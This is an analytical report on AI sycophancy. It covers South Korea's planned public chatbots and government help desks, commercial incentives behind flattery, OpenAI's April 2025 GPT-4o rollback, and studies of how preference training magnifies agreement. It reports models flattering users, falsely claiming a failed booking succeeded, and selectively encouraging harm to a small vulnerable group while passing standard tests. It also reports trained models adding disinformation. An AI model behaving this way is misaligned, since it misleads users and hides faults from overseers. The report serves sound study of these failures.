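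The programme's target is at least 10 million monthly users (박, 2026, *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*). This may be easier to reach than it looks, because SK Telecom's existing assistant already has more than 10 million and the company plans to relaunch it under the new brand (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*). Kakao's service will be available inside the messaging app that people already use. High early usage could therefore reflect existing customers and convenience more than the quality of the answers. ChatGPT, the obvious rival, had an estimated 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea, according to TechRadar.

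At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, President Lee Jae Myung asked why people would switch to the government's AI service from services they already found comfortable. OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로"... 15일 출시* reports that he proposed a "data dividend", which would give people larger economic benefits the more they used the service. He also opposed just making it free, and suggested giving people coupons so that the companies would compete for them. The next day the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the service would stay free for everyone and that the government would consider the dividend later, according to 세계일보's *대국민 AI 서비스 명칭 ‘모두의 AI’로 통합*. If the government adopts the dividend, it will be paying people to use a chatbot more, which most companies don't do.

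#### Whether it has launched

As of early December 2026, the service had not launched. On 2 December the ministry confirmed a launch date of 15 December, and the three companies were still making final checks (*AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, The Korea Times, 2026). The day before, SBS's *'모두의 AI' 이달 15일 출시…"유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달* reported that only people connected with the services could use the trial version. There are therefore no figures yet for use by the general public, and no outside measurements of how the assistants respond to a user who is wrong.

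Bae told the cabinet that the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions. Neither OhmyNews nor CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* names a test behind this, so for now the figure is only the minister's claim.

### General advisers and government help desks

America.gov is much narrower in purpose and only answers questions about federal services. Engadget reports that people can use it without an account and that its privacy policy prohibits keeping their messages. The government plans to let people enrol in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, or apply for a passport through the site in 2027.

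An executive order makes America.gov the single point of entry for the online services it covers. Visitor numbers will therefore be a poor measure of whether people like its answers, since many visitors will have nowhere else to go. If the site really keeps no messages, the government also can't use stored conversations to learn which answers pleased people. In both respects the site has less reason to flatter than the Korean services do, even though the models behind it come from private companies.

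Other governments have built similar help desks. TechRadar mentions GOV.UK Chat, which opened in the British government's app in May 2026, and VICA, a platform that more than 60 government agencies in Singapore use. ZüriCityGPT does similar work for one city. These services have less occasion to flatter, but they can still do harm when they do. A chatbot might agree with an applicant who wrongly believes they qualify for a benefit, and the applicant could then miss the deadline for another one.

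Some people in the industry think governments should build AI only for specific public services. John Park of the start-up AGI, Inc. told TechRadar that it isn't rational to pay for an unlimited general chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, because commercial AI changes so quickly. He would instead use AI in call centres, benefit applications and tax assistance. This would be cheaper, and success would be easier to define, since an office can check whether an application went through. But people would still ask commercial chatbots about their divorces and business ideas. A government that wants to offer franker advice on such matters has to build or host a general adviser, at extra cost.

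Of the three public programmes, only Apertus on Public AI's site and the Korean chatbots fit that description. The ministry plans to extend the Korean chatbots beyond conversation from 2027, with specialised agents for managing assets, planning for retirement and choosing housing. Kakao's trademark application already covers financial advice and help with taxes. KT is working with the property site Zigbang and the fashion retailer Musinsa, which could add a commercial bias to any tendency the models have to flatter.

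The safeguards for this are still under discussion. SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화* (2026) reports that in late November Park Yun-kyu, head of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, admitted that the programme's early planning had paid little attention to privacy and harmful side effects. The agency, a state body that helps to run the programme, was then discussing with the three consortiums how to protect personal data and restrict inappropriate behaviour by the AI.

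## How commercial incentives reach a model's answers

South Korea's ministry wants to judge its chatbots mainly by how many people use them. Companies also count their users, because users bring in money. To keep users, a company can release the version of its model that people respond to best, or reward the model in training for answers that people like. OpenAI did both in April 2025 and later explained how.

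### From revenue to the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Staff then run automatic tests on the new version and try it by hand. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers, and their patterns of use.

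In reinforcement learning, user approval can shape every answer the model practises on, while in an A/B test it can only affect the choice between versions that already exist. Flattery could still build up over several updates if a company keeps releasing whichever version people like best, even if no training run rewarded it.

Even a small weight on user approval may be enough to make a model favour flattery. Suppose a developer scores answers by R = (1 − w)P + wU, where P is the main reward signal, U is expected user approval, and w is the weight on approval. A candid answer gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, while a flattering one gets P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. With w = 0, the candid answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With w = 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. These numbers are made up, and a real system has many more signals, but a developer can tip a model towards flattery without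 meaning to by adding a signal that is useful for most other purposes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. The changes included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

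Little in the tests had pointed to this. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet the release process included no test for it. The company chose to rely on the good results despite a few testers' unease, and within a week it described this as "the wrong call".

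By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, dated 2 May, it said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because several changes went out at once, the two explanations don't establish how much the thumbs-up clicks contributed.

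The remark about the main signal counts against blaming the profit motive alone. OpenAI had the same investors and the same need for revenue before and after the April update. The update changed the mixture of rewards, and the older mixture had restrained flattery to some extent. So a commercial developer can train against flattery if it chooses to, though it can also lose control of the problem in a single update.

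After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and it planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes mostly affect which version it releases.

The first account includes a promise to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in the training signal. This would help if people tire of flattery or find out that the advice was bad. If they keep enjoying flattery, a long-term measure rewards it just as a short-term one does, and comes closer to measuring retention.

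### Retention as a target

Later reporting gives retention a larger role than OpenAI's accounts do. The main source is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to a summary by the technology site The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. By this account, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, and the company overruled it once A/B tests showed that users kept returning.

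OpenAI gives a milder account. It lists usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures, but says only that people liked the update. Both accounts can be true, but the difference matters because a developer might follow people's likes simply to make a better product, while return rates are much more closely tied to what a company earns.

The investigation also suggests that a single bad update isn't the full explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reward signal that OpenAI added in April can't have caused those conversations. Either earlier versions had learned to flatter in some other way, or some people respond like this to any chatbot that is warm enough.

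User growth has remained a target for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT missed a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem. In July 2026, seven months after the deadline, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion. Neither report says that OpenAI made its models more agreeable to reach the goal, but they suggest that an update that made people return less often would have been hard to defend inside the company.

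### Do people come back to a model that flatters them?

A retention target encourages flattery only if flattered people return. Myra Cheng, who also led the ELEPHANT study, has tested part of this with another group. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published under the same title in the journal Science in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

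In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. The researchers had picked four posts where readers blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the readers. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

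In the remaining experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, secretly instructed to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. The researchers checked that the flattering version approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

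The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points. Trust runs from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
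| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the live chat, their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher than with the disapproving model. The advice also seems to have affected what people would do. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

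These results fit the commercial explanation well, but they have two limitations. First, the experiments had no neutral condition. They compared flattery with a model that condemned the user, so people may have been avoiding condemnation as much as seeking praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that participants often took neutral answers as approval. A good adviser who says "you have a point about the money, but you owe her an apology" falls between flattery and condemnation, and the experiments didn't test whether people would leave such an adviser. Second, participants reported their intention to return after a single session, but nobody tracked whether they did.

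The participants weren't customers, so their preference would encourage flattery equally in any operator that rewarded return visits. In the experiment that varied the source, people rated the same text more highly if they thought a human had written it, but flattery changed their view of the dispute by about the same amount whichever source they believed. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. If people expect a public adviser to be neutral, its flattery could therefore do more damage than a company's.

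### Training a model on what its audience likes

The experiments with people don't involve any training, so researchers have trained small models on simulated users to see what happens when a developer rewards approval directly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues published the earlier result in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), about five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and used the new version in the next round. The simulated users asked for support with personal problems, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or opinions on politics.

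Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging some users to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded support for what they wanted to do. In the booking task, the tool always failed, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give the model a lower rating when it reported the failure honestly.

In the most worrying experiment, most of the simulated therapy users rewarded sensible advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Short descriptions of the users hinted at which group each belonged to. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. If something similar happened in a real product, averages over all users would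 hide it.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy results, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model began to talk people out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues also explain why user approval may be more dangerous than rater approval. A model in training usually has no information about the paid worker who will judge its answer, so it can only learn to exploit weaknesses that most workers share. Users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk, so a model trained on their approval could learn to exploit their individual weaknesses. I think this is the best argument that a consumer company's data are worse than a hired panel's, but it applies equally to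 a ministry that puts a thumbs-up button under its model's answers.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. They concede that the set-up for risky actions is unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a model can learn if a few users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so.

The simplest part of the finding then occurred in a real product, when OpenAI added thumbs-up data in an update to GPT-4o and the model became more agreeable. OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people, but it does say memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

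El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models competing for an audience rather than answering single users. They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a politician's biography, and a social media post from a news article. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the audience said about both versions.

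With text feedback, the trained Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained self. The trained Qwen won about 58% of the social media contests. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check how often the texts contained various faults. The percentages before and after training with text feedback were:

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
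| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model marketed a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

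The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which make the changes sound more dramatic than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches from Llama is roughly three more per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales also rose, although it won hardly any more contests than before, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself rather than from what the audience rewarded. The gain in persuasiveness did carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

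The study shows a model developing a fault that nobody asked for while it learned to please an audience, although none of these faults is flattery and a sales pitch isn't advice. The election task is the most relevant to a public adviser because competing for votes made the statements somewhat less honest even though nobody was selling anything.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business contracts

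Companies earn money from chatbots in several ways, and these don't all reward flattery equally.

A subscriber to ChatGPT Plus pays the same monthly price for ten questions or several hundred, and every answer uses computing power the company must pay for. A subscription business therefore profits from renewals rather than from long conversations as such. Cheng and colleagues measured how likely people were to return, which is a rough stand-in for renewal. Flattery helps such a business if it makes people feel the service is worth keeping, but hurts it if they come to think the answers are worthless.

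When advertising funds a model, each further message is another chance to show an advert. This gives the company a reason to prolong conversations, and the model can do this by praising the user and then asking an inviting question.

When a business buys a model, the people who use it are often not the ones paying for it. An employer who buys a coding assistant wants working software, and if the model approves a faulty program, the program will soon fail. This gives the seller a reason to make the model candid, at least about work the customer can check. But many business customers build products for consumers. A firm that runs a companion app wants its users to return, and may choose a model that encourages them to. A retailer that wants persuasive sales pitches is in a position much like the one El and Zou simulated.

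Advertising therefore probably creates the strongest pressure to flatter, subscriptions less, and business contracts the least. This ranking is inferred from how the payments work, not measured. Investors complicate it, because a company that needs to raise billions has a reason to show growth in weekly users even if those users pay nothing. The same model may also serve all of these customers, so habits it learned from consumers can affect its answers to businesses.

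### What flattery costs a company

Flattery can also lose a company money. OpenAI withdrew the April update three days after completing its release, and had to explain itself publicly twice. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped the company notice it. Platformer reports that OpenAI later changed both the specification that guides ChatGPT's answers and the model itself.

Lawsuits are another cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a complaint from a woman who says that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. She alleges that it helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. A court would have to decide whether the model's agreeableness played any part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* addresses the wider problem, using the April update to discuss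 where chatbots may need more oversight.

Pleasing consumers isn't the only way for an AI company to succeed, because it can also sell to professional customers. According to the report that Bloomberg relayed, OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. The report shows that a company can lose a large market while its consumer chatbot keeps growing, but it doesn't say that Anthropic's models won because they were more candid.

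Companies face these costs mainly when flattery is extreme or easy to detect. People complained about the April update because its flattery was so blatant. Users seldom have reason to complain about milder flattery, let alone sue over it.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, which came out after the April episode. On posts where forum readers had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. The threat of embarrassment had not removed ordinary flattery by then, though newer models may do better. The researchers doubt that market forces alone will remove it, and they want regulators to require tests for flattery before models are released.

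A public operator might not face all of these costs. If it has no business customers who check its work, it lacks one of the better commercial reasons for candour and needs another.

### Which links a public operator would cut

An operator that lives entirely on public money would cut these links automatically:

- **Income from users.** It doesn't need people to renew a subscription or look at adverts. An operator that charges fees or sells advertising, as the Korean companies may, keeps this link.
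- **Pressure from investors.** It has no share price or funding round that depends on growth in weekly users.
- **Payments for recommendations.** No advertiser pays it to favour a product, although commercial partners could bring this back.

It would cut the following links only if it decided to:

- **Use as the measure of success.** A ministry can count monthly users as eagerly as any company.
- **Choosing versions by popularity.** Any operator can run an A/B test and release the version that people liked more, over the objections of its own testers.
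- **Clicks in the reward.** Thumbs-up data cost a public body as little to collect as they cost OpenAI, and they teach a model the same things.
- **Knowledge of the user during training.** If the model can tell what kind of person is judging it, it can learn to please each kind differently.
- **Models and training text from companies.** A public body that uses these may inherit their flattery too.

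## What rater approval teaches when nothing is being sold

A ministry that collects no thumbs-up clicks may still pay raters to compare answers. If those raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training can turn that preference into a strong habit of agreeing. The strength of the habit depends on what the raters prefer, how hard the developer trains the model, and how often the model agreed with users before this training.

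### How a small preference grows

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers commonly fit these scores with the Bradley-Terry rule, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. Under this rule, the chance that raters prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

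The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If training works perfectly, the chance of each answer ends up proportional to its starting chance times an exponential of its score:

new chance of a ∝ starting chance of a × exp(r(a) / β)

Here β (beta) is the weight of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from where it started. DPO is designed to reach the same result.

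In an invented case, a user is mistaken and the model can only agree or correct the user. Before preference training it agrees 40% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the agreeing answer therefore scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/β). With β at 1, that factor is 1.22 and the model agrees 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, it is about 7.4 and the model agrees 83% of the time.

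| Raters prefer agreement in | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of comparisons | 39% | 38% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 97% |

Raters who prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons can produce a model that agrees 45% of the time or 83%, depending on how much training restrains it. A lightly restrained model earns the most reward by nearly always giving the answer that scores slightly better. If raters prefer agreement in only 49% of comparisons, strong training cuts the model's agreement rate from 40% to about 31%. Training on approval has no built-in pull towards flattery, and will magnify a slight preference for candour as readily as a slight preference for agreement.

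If the starting model had agreed with mistaken users only 1% of the time, the 55% raters would have raised that to about 7% at β = 0.1. A public developer therefore runs a smaller risk from the same raters if it starts with a model that rarely defers to mistaken users.

Nothing in either formula refers to who pays the raters or what the developer hopes to gain.

### A formal treatment, and a complication

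Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case, in which a model can give any number of answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference training.) Let A be 1 when an answer agrees with a mistaken user and 0 when it doesn't. They prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, a measure of how far two quantities rise together, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. In the invented case at β = 0.1 this comes to 0.43, which is the rise from 40% to 83%. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger training.)

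Shapira and colleagues show that agreement need not spread even when raters prefer it in most comparisons, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is lower than correction's, so very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, though, the model has mostly dropped the gushing answers and gives more of the subtle ones, and its total rate of agreement rises from 40% to about 47%. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that raters who dislike obvious flattery can still train a model to flatter discreetly.

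Shapira and colleagues then looked for the effect in real reward models. They used factual questions where the user either adds a wrong guess or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the supportive answers scored higher on average.

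That is a large minority, but on most questions the reward models scored the correction higher. In the next test, the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple way to optimise for the score without retraining the model. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others.

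A version of the same model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it. The main weakness is that the two sets of answers came from different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement.

The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from growing, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In the two-answer case, that amount is 0.2, exactly the advantage the raters gave to agreement. The correction is hard to apply because the developer needs a program that can detect when the user is mistaken and when an answer agrees. Shapira and colleagues didn't test it on a trained model, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

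### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the rater explanation on 15,000 comparisons from the company's HH-RLHF data. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic formula, much like the Bradley-Terry rule, in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's score.

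The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that were truthful, and answers that matched the user's beliefs, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A 55% preference for agreement, as in the invented case, is therefore within the range real raters have shown, at least when the two answers are otherwise alike.

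When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. We would expect this if agreement is only one of several things that raters reward.

ELEPHANT, the test of advice by Cheng and colleagues, also found a similar pattern in preference data. Its first version examined 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to avoid suggesting real action. Accepting the framing and avoiding action are probably the more harmful faults in an adviser, because a person can receive sympathy and still hear that the plan is bad. A later version covered four datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it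 found as small.

### Three datasets, three sizes of effect

The most detailed check of the rater explanation, published by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in October 2026, also weakens it the most. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and marked whether any agreement was inappropriate. Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer had more of a given quality, minus the share in which it had less.

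| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for agreeableness (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin for inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Margin for inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

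Preferred answers were more agreeable in all three, but much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. When the researchers counted only unwarranted agreement, the margins shrank to about two points or less. This is partly because raters also justifiably disliked answers that challenged a user who was right, as the last row shows.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. These are the margins for agreeableness, in points:

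| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

The fourth row matters most for an adviser because it covers people who have misjudged a conflict or how they treated someone. In these cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The paper reports any cell with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few, chance alone can shift a margin by more than ten points. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the contrast between the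 datasets.

How much Chatbot Arena voters favour agreement also depends on how users present themselves. When users made a false claim but invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. When users were defensive or had plainly made up their minds, voters favoured agreement more strongly, even where the user was right.

Community Alignment's low margin is not enough reason for a public developer to simply use its data, because a near-zero average can hide strong preferences that cancel out. Among its American annotators, preferred answers to false factual claims were more agreeable by 10.1 points, while preferred answers to contested claims about the user's own character or abilities were less agreeable by 14.2 points. Language doesn't explain the low average, since the English part of the data has a margin of only 0.7 points.

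All the authors did this work at Meta, a commercial developer with an interest in whether people blame feedback data for flattery. Several of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. Their code is public. Two other graders, from Anthropic and Google, produced margins in the same direction for all three datasets, but the graders often gave different verdicts on individual answers. The default grader marked 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement, while the most lenient marked 31%.

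In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more generally that sycophancy researchers rarely ask people whether they find an answer flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did compare their grader with human judgements, and it agreed with the majority on 92% of 299 answers. But the judges were three of the study's authors, who already shared a definition.

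### Replacing the raters with an AI judge

If human raters favour agreement, a public developer might prefer an AI judge. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, which they hope can avoid inheriting human biases. But the second part of the Meta study shows how an AI judge can still reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a catalogue of about 3,600 values that had come up in real conversations with AI. They deliberately picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote a scoring rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics required it. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections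 even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The judge scored one copy by a rubric that emphasised the value and the other by a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the copies trained on the opposites with 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. The figure for a copy trained with a neutral judge was 37.9%. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, and the largest gap, about six points, was for supportiveness.

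The gap grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and nearly 3 after 1,000. This fits the formula, in which stronger training magnifies whatever earns a higher score. The researchers stopped at 1,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show where the gap would have levelled off.

The values were chosen to produce the effect, so the 2.95-point effect doesn't estimate what an ordinary rubric does. With 20 randomly selected values, the effect went in either direction. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9% even with the neutral judge, so most of this model's inappropriate agreement didn't depend on the value in the rubric.

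Even so, the result is awkward for public bodies, whose charters are likely to contain words such as "respect", "empathy" and "putting users first". Under the rubric for user-centricity, for instance, the judge was supposed to reward answers that treat users as the authority on their own situation. A committee could approve such a value without noticing that the rubric derived from it penalises answers that correct the user. The developer would need to read the rubrics and test which answers score well under them.

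### Agreement that appears after training

The third part of the study covers what happens when people use a finished model. Many assistants keep notes on their users and add these notes before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They used 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to get the model to approve a false, distorted or disputed claim.

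Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

Earlier conversation had a weaker effect. A long exchange in a user's voice, without any profile, raised the rate by about two points, even when that user was a different person. A long series of science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect, but the rate stayed above its starting level.

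A public assistant that helps people claim benefits has a good reason to store their age, family and income. If it also adds those facts to the prompt when someone asks about a quarrel with their brother, it may become more agreeable, even with no commercial motive and no further training. Leaving the profile out of questions that don't need it would be an easy precaution.

The size of the effect in real use is uncertain. The researchers expect their figures to be too high, because invented people state their views more clearly and consistently than real people do. One of the 14 models also served as the grader.

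Without any profile, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, although companies with commercial interests had made all 14 models. Three of the four Claude models were below 1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were above 40%. Another Claude model wrote the test messages, which may have given the Claude models tested some advantage. But the profit motive alone can't easily explain a difference this large, since Google and Anthropic both have one. The companies must differ in how they train their models, or in how much they care about this fault.

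### From margins to models, and what raters are asked

Putting the measured margins into the formula does not reliably predict how much flattery each dataset would cause, because the result depends on how we treat ties. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Agreement is therefore preferred 55% of the time if we split the ties evenly and 59% if we drop them. For the invented model that starts at 40% and trains at β = 0.1, the formula gives agreement in 85% of answers with the first figure and 96% with the second. Neither treatment is right, because in a tie the rater chose for some other reason, such as accuracy or length, and the reward model learns from that choice as well.

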